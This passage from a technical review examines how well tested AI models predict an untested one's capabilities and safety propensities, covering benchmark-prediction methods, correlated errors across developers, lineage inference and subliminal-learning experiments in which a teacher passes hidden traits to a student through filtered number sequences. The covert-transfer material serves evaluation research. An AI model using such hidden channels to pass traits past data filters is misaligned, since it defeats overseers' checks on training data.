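The correlation between the target's figures and the reference's is 1 − s + sρ, the same factor that shrinks each slope. If s is 0.4, the correlation is 0.6 for an unrelated system (ρ = 0) and 0.9 for a relative with ρ = 0.75. A laboratory that only wants to predict T's pressure should therefore use the closest relative it has tested as the reference.

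Evidence from AI test sets supports this. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied 2,934 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, using records of which models were derived from which others. Their method, based on matrix factorisation, gives every model and every question a list of numbers and adjusts them until they reproduce the known right and wrong answers. A penalty keeps the numbers of parent and child models close together. Compared with ordinary matrix factorisation, this method raised the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7–10 percentage points on some tasks.

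The same method reached a correlation of 0.719 among models derived from one base model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and 0.579 across a mixed collection. This gap is weak evidence that staying within a family helps, because the first figure comes from only 18 held-out models, and by the usual approximation its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. The improvement over ordinary matrix factorisation is better evidence that ancestry helps.

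Tamura and colleagues also estimated a model's results by simply averaging those of its immediate relatives. Within the Qwen family, the averages correlated with actual results at 0.612 on a test of multi-step reasoning, but at only 0.175 on a test of following instructions. They infer that further training changes instruction-following more than it changes specialised knowledge or complex reasoning. In the mixed collection, however, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.379 and 0.373.

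If Tamura and colleagues' inference is right, how closely two systems are related depends on the trait being compared. They may be very similar in what they know but much less so in how they respond to instructions. Whether a model stays within its permissions is plausibly more like how it responds to instructions, so a parent's safety record could be a poorer guide than its test scores suggest. That is a guess, since Tamura and colleagues did not test unsafe behaviour.

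### What happens when the rule meets a stranger

A rule that works well for relatives can be misleading about other systems. Suppose the laboratory standardises its pressure figures, so that each system's figures have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It fits a prediction rule on relatives whose correlation with R is 0.9. The best rule is to multiply R's figure by 0.9, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is

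√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44.

Now the laboratory applies the rule to unrelated systems, whose correlation with R is only 0.6. The typical error becomes

√(1 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.9²) ≈ 0.85.

Guessing the average for every situation would give an error of 1, so the rule is now only a little better than having no reference.

Most of the increase in error is unavoidable with R as the reference, because even the best rule for strangers, which multiplies R's figure by 0.6, has a typical error of 0.80. The more serious problem is that the laboratory expects an error of 0.44. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains 95% of the relatives' figures will contain only about 68% of the strangers'.

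An evaluator can check for this problem by fitting the rule without one family of models and then predicting that family's results. Holding out randomly chosen models is a weaker check, because most of them will have relatives among the models used for fitting. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the stricter check for methods that predict results on a whole test set from a tenth of its questions. It held out each of five families in turn, including 58 or 59 Qwen models and 20 from Meta's Llama family. The best method in the ordinary comparison still did best, but the confidence intervals of some others now overlapped with its own. A comparison that has relatives in both the fitting data and the test data may therefore overstate how clearly one method wins.

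Predictions can still be informative for models unrelated to the reference systems. *PhyloLM* (2024) describes a "genetic" distance between models, based on how similarly they continue the same pieces of text. With one family left out at a time, predictions from these distances had an average correlation of 0.68 with the models' actual test scores. The predictions also distinguished between models within a family, not just between generally strong and weak families. However, the correlation doesn't show whether the predicted scores were too high or too low overall.

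### Predicting relatives or comparing them with strangers

The reference that best predicts a behaviour can be the worst one for finding its cause. Suppose the laboratory could also use Q, a system with a ρ of 0 with every system in the comparison, including R's family. In the amplified case, the slopes on Q's pressure are 1.8 and 1.2, so the estimate of β is 0.6, which is too small but has the right sign. In the reversed case, the estimate is also 0.6. In the spurious case, both slopes are 0.6 and the false effect disappears.

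Q achieves this because it is equally inaccurate for every system. Its correlation with the pressure of R's family is only 0.6, where R's own is 1, so R is the better choice for a laboratory that wants to predict its next model, but Q is much safer for testing whether agentic training makes models more sensitive to pressure. Q's relatedness has to be the same for every system, but it needn't be zero. If ρ were 0.5 for all of them, Q would work equally well for this test, and its correlation would rise to 0.8.

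Such a reference may be hard to find among AI systems, since many developers train on overlapping data and some train on the outputs of other developers' models. Before relying on R, the laboratory could at least check whether the systems most like R also have unusually high or low levels of the property under study.

### Which assumptions fail for AI systems?

Ciccone and Papaioannou derive the formula under assumptions that they chose for countries and industries. One is that the deviations are jointly normal, which implies that each system's deviations follow a bell curve. Failure rates can't follow one exactly, because they lie between 0% and 100% and often cluster at one end. This assumption probably matters least, because the formula for b depends only on variances and correlations and so still holds if the deviations are skewed. The weighted average of R's gap and the common gap would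 still be the best straight-line guess, although a curved rule might do better.

The assumption that every unit's deviations have the same variance is more doubtful. A small or narrowly trained model may well have larger deviations than a broadly trained one. If T's deviations have twice the standard deviation of R's, the factor for T's slope becomes 1 − s + 2sρ. With s at 0.4 and ρ at 0.75, this is 1.2. T's own slope would then be too large even before the evaluator compared it with anything, which can't happen in the original model.

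The formula also gives the value the estimate approaches as the number of situations grows. A safety evaluation might have only 20 kinds of situation, in which case two systems with a true relatedness of zero will typically show a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction by chance. With as many situations as Nunn had industries, the figure would be about 0.07. The formula also treats industries as independent draws, whereas situations in AI tests are often variations on one template. A hundred variations may therefore provide far less information than a hundred independent situations.

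The most doubtful assumption is that neither the behaviour under study nor anything connected with it influences x. Ciccone and Papaioannou deliberately set aside the possibility of such influence to isolate the bias that comes from the reference. But developers change their training in response to what they see in tests.

Suppose that, before safety training, one system's rate of unsafe action rises by 1 point per unit of pressure and another's by 3. Their developer gives the first system one unit of safety training and the second two, and each unit lowers the slope by 0.5. The slopes are then 0.5 and 2. Even if the pressure figures for both systems were exact, the regression would show the slope rising by 1.5 with each unit of safety training.

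Measuring pressure on each system separately can introduce a related problem. In a 2019 version of the paper, Ciccone and Papaioannou point out that a country's observed industry characteristics may depend on x. Firms in a country with weak courts, for instance, may avoid customised inputs that they would otherwise use. An economist wants to know what each industry would look like if every country had the same courts. Similarly, agentic training may make a system fail less often with permitted means, which lowers its measured pressure. Replacing R's figures with T's own removes the error from using a stand-in, but T's figures may include part of the training effect that the evaluator is trying to study.

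## How well do the scores of tested AI systems predict an untested one?

Score predictions are easier to check than driver estimates, because nobody knows a driver's true effect. Researchers take models whose scores they know, hide most of the results for some of them (the targets), and compare the predictions with the hidden scores. The better methods are often within two or three percentage points for targets that perform about as well as the tested models. For targets stronger than all the tested models, most methods do worse than averaging the target's scores on a few random questions.

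### How the methods work

The simplest way to estimate T's score on a test set is to give it a random sample of the questions, say 50, and use its share of right answers. This needs no reference system and has no bias, but it is noisy. If T's true score is 70%, the estimate is off by about 5 percentage points on average.

Regression uses the tested models to get more out of the same 50 answers. Each tested model supplies a row of data, with its answers to the 50 questions (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and its score on the whole test set. The regression then looks for weights that make

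predicted score = w₀ + w₁q₁ + … + w₅₀q₅₀

come close to the tested models' real scores, and the evaluator puts T's answers into the formula. With perhaps 60 tested models and 50 weights, an ordinary regression would mostly fit chance patterns. Ridge regression reduces this problem by penalising large weights.

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, gives each model an ability θ. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

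1 / (1 + e^(−(aθ − b))).

Here a higher b means a harder question, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with b = 0 and a 27% chance with b = 2. The evaluator estimates a and b for every question from the tested models' answers, then finds the ability that best fits T's 50 answers. The formula then gives T's chance of answering each remaining question correctly. T's estimated score is the average over all the questions, using its real results on the 50 and these chances on the rest.

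One method chooses "anchor" questions for T to answer. It groups questions that the same tested models tend to get right, and uses the most central question in each group as the anchor. If a group contains 40 of a test set's 1,000 questions, T's answer to its anchor counts for 4% of the estimate.

All these methods need some of T's answers on the test set in question. Low-rank completion doesn't, if T has scores on other test sets. It works like the matrix factorisation that Tamura and colleagues used, but on a table with a row for each model, a column for each test set and many empty cells. In a rank-2 version, every model and every test set gets two numbers. If T's numbers are 2 and −1 and a coding test's are 6 and 3, the method predicts that T will score 2 × 6 + (−1) × 3 = 9 points above the average on that test. The method works out T's two numbers from its scores on a few test sets,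 then uses them to predict its scores on all the others.

### Similar targets and stronger targets

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on their 19 test sets, using 50 answers from each target. In one comparison, a random quarter of the models were the targets and the rest were the tested models. In the other, the weakest half were the tested models and the strongest 30% were the targets, as when a developer has results only for older and weaker systems. They repeated each comparison 100 times. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

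| Method | Random targets | Stronger targets |
|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Regression that selects its own questions (Lasso) | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Joint optimisation of questions and weights | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Anchor questions, weighted by group size | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor questions with regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
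| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Item response theory combined with anchors | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Regression corrected with the target's answers (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

For random targets, regression on random questions cut the error by 37% on average across the test sets. Searching 10,000 sets of questions for the best one increased the reduction to only 42%.

For stronger targets, the same regression had an error of 13.6 points with 50 questions, about three times the plain average's 4.6. With 200 questions, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's fell only to 11.1. Quadrupling the number of questions would have halved random error, so most of the regression's error must be bias.

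To see how this bias can arise, suppose a test set has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and every tested model fails all the hard ones. The hard questions then don't affect any tested model's score, so the regression learns only to predict a model's score as 60% of its share of right answers on the easy questions. If T gets all the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right, its true score is 90%, but the regression predicts 60%. A random sample would include some hard questions and give about 90% on average.

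Item response theory and weighted anchors lost much less accuracy, probably because their estimates use T's own answers directly. AIPW was the only method that still beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 test sets. It measures the regression's error on the questions T has answered and corrects the estimate accordingly.

In Zhang and colleagues' averaged results, the plain average beats every other method for stronger targets if it gets twice as many questions. It had an error of 3.1 points with 100 questions, whereas the best rival had 4.0 with 50. They conclude that the same is true for random targets, but there the plain average had an error of 3.3 points with 100 questions and regression had 2.9 with 50.

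### What similarity measures

To find out which targets are hard to predict, Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each target's right and wrong answers were to those of the tested models. For a pair of models, the similarity is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Agreement is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what the two models' scores would produce if their answers were unrelated. If both score 80%, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A target's overall similarity is its average similarity to all the tested models.

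Zhang and colleagues then compared similarity with error. Very high and very low scores are easier to estimate from a sample, so they divided each error by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the target's true score. Less similar targets tended to have larger errors under nearly every method except the plain average. AIPW also showed this pattern. For regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 test sets. On ImageNet, a test of image recognition, AIPW with 50 questions had smaller errors overall than the plain average with 100, but larger errors for the least similar targets.

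This measure differs from the relatedness ρ in the bias formula because it counts agreement on questions that all models find hard, as well as agreement from shared unusual strengths and weaknesses, which ρ measures. It also depends on how close the two models' scores are. If T scores 90% and a tested model 50%, they can agree on at most 60% of the questions. The expected agreement is 50%, so their similarity can't exceed 0.2, even if T was built directly from the other model. A low similarity may therefore mean only that T is much stronger.

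*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* has two experiments that help separate the effects of a model's strength and its family. Its own method selects questions that are informative but not redundant, then fits a regression that can also use pairs of answers. In both experiments, the method used a tenth of each test set's questions and 30 tested models.

When the strongest 30% were the targets and the tested models came from the weakest half, the method's typical error rose from 1.9 to 11.4 points. The plain average had an error of 3.8 and AIPW 3.6. Based on the reported rank correlations, the method put about 24% of pairs of strong models in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average. The method's average absolute error was 10.5 points, close to its typical error, which is what we would expect if it underestimated most of the strong models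 by roughly the same amount. Drawing the tested models from the weakest 70%, which left no gap below the targets, reduced the typical error only to 8.6.

In the held-out-family experiment from the previous section, the method's typical error rose only from 1.90 to 1.92 points. The tested models still covered the full range of scores, so the held-out models came from a new family but were not unusually strong or weak. In these experiments, predictions were much less accurate for models stronger than all the tested ones, but only slightly less accurate for models with no close relatives among them. The family result is less certain for AI systems in general, because it covers only five families, and models from different families may still share training data.

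### Two numbers for 133 test sets

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) are more optimistic in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 test sets, though only 2,604 of the 11,172 possible pairs of model and test set (23.3%) had a score. They found that two numbers per model largely determine its results on all the test sets.

They have two kinds of evidence for this. When they hid known scores and predicted them by low-rank completion, using two factors gave the lowest error. In parts of the table with no empty cells, two factors also explained more than 90% of the variance between models. The second result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because those parts are small. One has 13 test sets but only six models, and once the averages are subtracted, five factors would explain all the variance in any table with six models.

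The first factor is general capability. All 133 test sets load on it in the same direction, and it ranks the models in much the same order as their average scores do. The second factor separates kinds of task, with long documents and coding at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other.

The BenchPress prediction method first stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. It then predicts a score from the model's general level, the test set's general level and a two-factor correction. With half of each model's known scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points.

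In a harder trial, closer to a real release, the researchers tested BenchPress on each of 27 models. They fitted it only to models released earlier and gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores. The median errors were 9.2, 4.8 and 2.6 points. Part of the improvement comes from counting the scores given to BenchPress as predictions with zero error. If a model has 25 known scores and BenchPress gets ten of them, ten of the 25 errors are zero by definition. The median is the 13th smallest error, which is only the third smallest of the 15 real errors. The 9.2-point figure is barely affected by this and gives a better idea of how hard it is to predict a new model's scores from very little evidence.

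The same counting rule affects their best-known result, that five test sets predict the rest of a model's scores to within 3.9 points. They also chose the five that worked best on this table, so the error for new models may well be larger.

### What makes a prediction reliable?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also changed the data available to BenchPress to see what its accuracy depends on. Errors grew when they removed the models whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's, and when they reduced the number of known scores for the target. To test the effect of age, they predicted the scores of the newest third of models from either the oldest or the middle third, with three known scores for each target. Predictions from the middle third were more accurate.

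Removing every other model from the target's developer had no clear effect on the errors. The p-values were 0.011 for percentage errors and 0.094 for errors in points, against a threshold of 0.01. Zeng and Papailiopoulos infer that BenchPress relies on similar score patterns, not on the developer's identity. That fits the result for held-out families, but a p-value of 0.011 is hardly evidence that the developer makes no difference. They also cite Burnham's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found a developer-specific component in addition to general capability.

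BenchPress can partly identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a second model to estimate the size of each error from how much several prediction methods disagreed and how much relevant data the table contained. Among the fifth of predictions that it rated most reliable, the median error was 1.8 points. An evaluator could accept those predictions and run the other tests. But the second model was trained on errors for known models, so it could underestimate the errors for a target unlike any of them.

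### Comparing answers instead of scores

A score leaves out most of what a model's answers contain. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, use the saved answers themselves, even when two models have answered different questions. They turn each question and each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. They then compare every answer from one model with every answer from the other, and give more weight to pairs whose questions are alike. The weighted average is the affinity A between the models, and their squared distance is

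D² = A(T,T) + A(R,R) − 2A(T,R).

If two models each have an affinity of 0.9 with themselves and 0.8 with each other, the squared distance between them is 0.2. If their affinity with each other were 0.5, the squared distance would be 0.8. The method uses these distances to place all the models on a map, then predicts T's score from its position, for example by averaging the scores of its nearest neighbours.

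Helm and colleagues tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks in mathematics, translation, medicine and law. With one answered question per task, the map had an average error of 13.7 points, compared with 29.2 for the target's score on that question. With eight questions, the target's own average had a lower error than the map, at 9.2 points compared with 10.9. Combining methods reduced the error to 7.3.

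The map can also predict T's score on a task from which it has no answers. With all 93 models, its error was 10.4 points, about the same as the 10.5 for low-rank completion. With only ten models, its error was 12.0 points, compared with 13.9 for low-rank completion. On a second collection, with 45 models and 16 tasks, the map was clearly better even with all the models, with an error of 7.0 points compared with 9.6. Saved answers therefore seem most useful when few models have scores. These averages combine strong and weak targets, so they don't show whether the map works beyond the range of the tested models.

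### Do two numbers suffice?

Differences in which results the researchers hid and which they kept explain most of the apparent conflict between the claim that two numbers nearly determine a model's scores and the failure to predict the strongest models' scores.

| Trial | Targets | Data for fitting | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Random quarter of models | All other models, including any relatives | 2.9 |
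| Zhang and colleagues | Strongest 30% | Weakest half, including any weaker relatives | 13.6 |
| *Efficient Benchmarking* | Strongest 30% | 30 models from the weakest half | 11.4 |
| *Efficient Benchmarking* | One whole family | 30 models of all strengths from other families | 1.9 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Half of each model's scores | Its other scores and all other models | 4.6 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 27 later releases | Earlier models and one score from the target | 9.2 |

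The errors aren't strictly comparable, since some are averages, some are medians and some give extra weight to large misses. The first four trials also predict a score from answers on the same test set, whereas the last two predict it from other test sets. Still, the pattern is fairly clear, with small errors when the fitting data include models about as strong as the target and large errors when they don't. Zhang and colleagues split the models by score and not by family, so the tested models could include a weaker model from a strong target's family, but the errors were still large.

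BenchPress had plenty of data about the target's own level in the trial that gave the 4.6-point error, because it had half of the target's known scores. The error doubled when it had only one of those scores and data only from earlier models. This second trial is still easier than predicting the strongest 30% of models from the weakest half, since a new model isn't necessarily stronger than every earlier one.

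Explaining 90% of the variance also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The 84 models range from very small ones to the strongest available in May 2026, so their scores vary widely. If the scores on a test set have a standard deviation of 20 points, two factors that explain 90% of the variance still leave a typical error of √0.1 × 20, or about 6 points. Predictions with that much error can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but often not two leading models from each other.

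For the laboratory in the opening example, whether T is stronger than every model it has tested may matter more than whether T is related to R. If T is stronger, a regression on older models' answers will probably underestimate it. For a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking, an underestimate makes T look safer than it is.

### From capabilities to propensities

Nearly all of this evidence concerns capabilities. Zhang and colleagues used only test sets that score answers as right or wrong. *Efficient Benchmarking* also includes scores for the quality of summaries and the success of computer programs. The 133 test sets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected include some on safety, false statements and human preference, but the main error figures pool these with mathematics and coding. One test set, labelled "Safety", is among the five with the weakest loadings on general capability,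 which weakly suggests that general capability predicts safe behaviour less well than it predicts most other results.

There are also reasons to expect the methods to work less well for propensities. In item response theory, the chance of success always rises with ability, for any question that stronger models do better on. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model of propensities, success is likely only when the propensity is within a range, so one rising curve would fit badly. Low-rank completion depends on results that rise and fall together across many tests, and results for unauthorised actions may not do that.

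Rare behaviour is also hard to estimate. If T takes an unauthorised action in 1% of runs, a test of 50 runs has about a 60% chance of including no such action. An evaluator would then have to rely mainly on other models' results, which is risky when T is unlike them.

Comparing saved answers may be more promising, because a transcript can show hesitation, requests for permission or attempts to get around a restriction even when the final score is the same. Helm and colleagues compared answers to predict task scores, so it is still unknown whether the approach works for unsafe actions. A laboratory with enough transcripts could test this by hiding its newest models' rates of unsafe action and predicting them from the older models.

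## How alike do common developers, base models and training data make AI systems?

Score predictions lost little accuracy when a target's whole family was missing from the data. This could mean that family hardly matters, or that models from different families are already much alike. Studies of the mistakes models make mostly support the second explanation. Models that share a developer or base model make more similar mistakes than other pairs, but two accurate models from different developers can be just as alike. Experiments show that one model can pass specific traits to another through training data, usually most strongly when both started from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

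### Why raw agreement misleads

The simplest measure of likeness is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. But accurate models agree mostly because they are both right. If two models each score 90% and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of the questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models that pick at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time.

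This measure ignores how often the models fail on the same questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose one that includes both kinds of overlap, called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). It adjusts for chance in the same way as Zhang and colleagues' similarity, but it treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For questions with k options and models with accuracies a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is

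a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

The first term is the chance that unrelated models are both right, and the second is the chance that they make the same mistake.

Suppose T and R each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 74 and both are wrong on 14, and they choose the same wrong answer on 9 of those 14.

| Measure | Calculation | T and R | Unrelated models with the same scores |
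|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (74 + 9)/100 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 9/14 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Zhang and colleagues' similarity | (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) | 0.63 | 0 |
| CAPA | (0.83 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) | 0.51 | 0 |

The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a tiny shift in those probabilities barely affects the result, even if it changes a model's top answer. But the formula gives two identical models a CAPA of 0 if they assign 50% to each of two options on every question, so a higher CAPA could partly reflect greater confidence. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with other measures, so confidence probably doesn't fully explain their results.

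Unlike the relatedness ρ, all these measures also count what every system has in common. If a question misleads every model toward the same wrong option, or the answer key is wrong, models with entirely separate origins will still choose the same option. Average agreement is therefore weak evidence of shared origin, and differences in agreement between pairs of models are better evidence.

### Accurate models make the same mistakes

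Kim and colleagues compared every pair of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face and one from HELM.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Chance agreement when both are wrong | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.423 | 0.60 |
| Increase for the same company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
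| Increase for the same architecture | 0.076 | No data |

Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. The increases come from regressions that also include the models' accuracy and, for Hugging Face, their size and generation.

Accuracy matters at least as much as origin. On HELM, the regression predicts an agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The prediction rises to 0.62 if they share a company, and to 0.74 if they have different companies but are both one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the predicted agreement is 0.54 both for two models of average accuracy with the same company and architecture, and for two models that share neither but are two standard deviations more accurate than average.

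Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, and some such models may be very closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement of a direct relationship between them. The figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model. Agreement of 99.87% is hard to explain without a common origin, but an evaluator who sorted models by company would count the Google and Writer models as unrelated.

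Goel and colleagues found the same convergence in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, since similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models with instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), but its cause remains unclear. Models from different developers may still share an origin, because one developer may train on another's outputs or both may train on the same web pages. Both studies date from 2025, so they don't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are even more alike.

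Multiple-choice questions are also far from the behaviour a safety evaluator cares about. Kim and colleagues' third data set is a little closer, because it involves judgement. Twenty models rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and each model's error was its rating minus a human's. The errors of two models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. Being from the same company raised the correlation by 0.02, too little to distinguish from zero with only twenty models.

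### Forecasting errors and the shared outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation between the forecasting errors of three developers' models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, where yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77.

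Some answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions because all three models were right and extremely confident. Without these questions, the average correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers don't appear to explain the result. However, this check can miss questions whose answers only one or two of the models had seen.

A more serious problem is that the outcome is part of every model's error. Take two forecasters with nothing in common, who give random probabilities around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the answers are yes, the outcome adds a variance of 0.25 to each forecaster's errors, and the forecasts add only 0.04. The errors then have a correlation of

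0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86,

which is higher than the correlation Spiro found. So 0.77 does not by itself show that the three models share blind spots. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier work and not from the same questions. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no.

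More convincingly, all three models erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance of a yes by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as possible causes, but the study can't separate their effects. Three models are also too few to estimate how similarity varies between developers.

### Inferring family trees from outputs

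Company names are an unreliable guide to models' origins, so researchers have tried to infer those origins from the models' outputs. *PhyloLM* was an early attempt. It has each model continue 128 pieces of text 32 times each, calculates "genetic" distances between models from the continuations, and turns the distances into a tree with a standard algorithm from population genetics. The distances also helped to predict test scores.

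The method recovered the correct family tree for five descendants of Mistral 7B, whose makers had published their ancestry, when it used mathematical texts. When it used computer code, it got the branching right but misplaced the root. Among 111 open models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. The OPT, Pythia and Falcon families were more mixed, and some of their models had trained on versions of the same web crawl. Similar outputs can therefore indicate a shared origin without showing whether the models share weights or data.

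Later methods compare more of the output or check their results more carefully. PhyloLM compares only the first four characters of each continuation when two models divide text into different units. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *LLM DNA* that this may not reflect whole sentences. They convert each model's full answers to 600 prompts into numbers that represent meaning, then compress these into a short profile. Across 305 models, the profiles suggested undocumented relationships. *TokenPrint* (2026) calibrates its similarity scores against pairs of models with a known relationship and treats a high score as a hypothesis to check further.

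That caution seems right. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a model's nearest neighbour belonged to its documented family in 59.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% by chance. But when the same method divided all the models into 19 groups, the groups barely matched the families. So only very close matches are informative about a model's family. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's trees also don't show which model came from which, and that they put every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the parent of others.

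An evaluator could use these methods to look for undisclosed relatives of R. But it would be circular to use them to prove that a common origin makes models alike, because they identify a common origin by the models' likeness.

### How a model passes on a trait

Experiments can avoid this circularity by creating the shared origin. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the procedure and repeats part of it. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and then have it write sequences of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train a student model on the rest. They train a control student on numbers from the same teacher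 model without the instruction. If only the non-control student names owls as its favourite animal, the trait must have passed through the numbers.

The original study found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights, and its theory suggests why. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument for a teacher and a student that begin with the same weights. Giving the teacher its trait moves its weights a distance ε in a direction u of length 1. Training on the teacher's data then changes the student's weights by d. The squared distance between the two models changes by

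|d|² − 2ε(d · u).

If d is small enough and points partly in the direction u, this is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher. Suppose the models have only two weights, and giving the teacher the trait moved its first weight by 1. If training on the numbers moves the student's weights by 0.3 and 0.2, the squared distance falls from 1 to 0.7² + 0.2² = 0.53. Because the models started with the same weights, the movement in the first weight tends to give the student the trait. In a model with different starting weights, the same movement might have an unrelated effect.

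*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers evidence for this account from inside the models. It compares two versions of OLMo 3, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. For each of ten traits, the researchers found a direction in a model's internal activity that produces the trait. Directions from either version helped predict the text that the other wrote under the influence of the same trait. Directions from one model family did not help predict text from another family.

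A shared starting point isn't enough, however. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiments, teacher and student always shared a base model, but the effect was large in Qwen2.5-7B, smaller in Gemma 3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. One Qwen student, whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump, mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. An evaluator who knew only that R had taught T could not safely predict even the direction of the change.

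### Is a common start necessary?

Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this directly in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) by training students on number sequences while varying what teacher and student had in common. Most of their models were small, with 160 million weights for Pythia and about a billion for OLMo. They counted a run as a success if the student was more likely than every control student to name the teacher's favourite animal.

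| What teacher and student share | Successful runs (%) | Median rise in successful runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights only | 47 | 6.0 |
| Pythia: order of training data only | 16 | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19 | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86 | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights only | 37 | 2.1 |
| OLMo: body of training data only | 48 | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37 | 2.5 |
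| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14 | 2.5 |

The success rate exceeded chance in every row, so neither common starting weights nor common data is necessary for the trait to pass between models. The trait was still far more likely to pass between copies of the same model, and the effect was larger. The second column understates this difference because it leaves out the unsuccessful runs.

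It is less clear which partial resemblance matters more. In Pythia, sharing starting weights helped much more than sharing a data order, but in OLMo, sharing a body of data helped slightly more than sharing starting weights. Tang and colleagues also discovered that published Pythia models with supposedly different starting weights had the same ones, so they had to train replacements.

Students can also learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. In this case, students had no consistent advantage when they and the teacher were copies of the same model, and the trait passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But the probabilities include those for animal names, so the trait is not well hidden. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely next words, leaving out the animal names removed almost all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.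 Developers increasingly use this kind of training. Outsiders usually can't see a closed model's full probabilities, so it probably increases similarity more among one developer's models than between competitors' models.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. The smallest Pythia model passed its trait to every larger model with up to 2.8 billion weights, but picked up little from any of them. A correlation such as ρ is the same in both directions, so it cannot represent this asymmetry. Knowing that R was T's teacher gives an evaluator information that the similarity of their answers does not.

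### How fragile is the effect?

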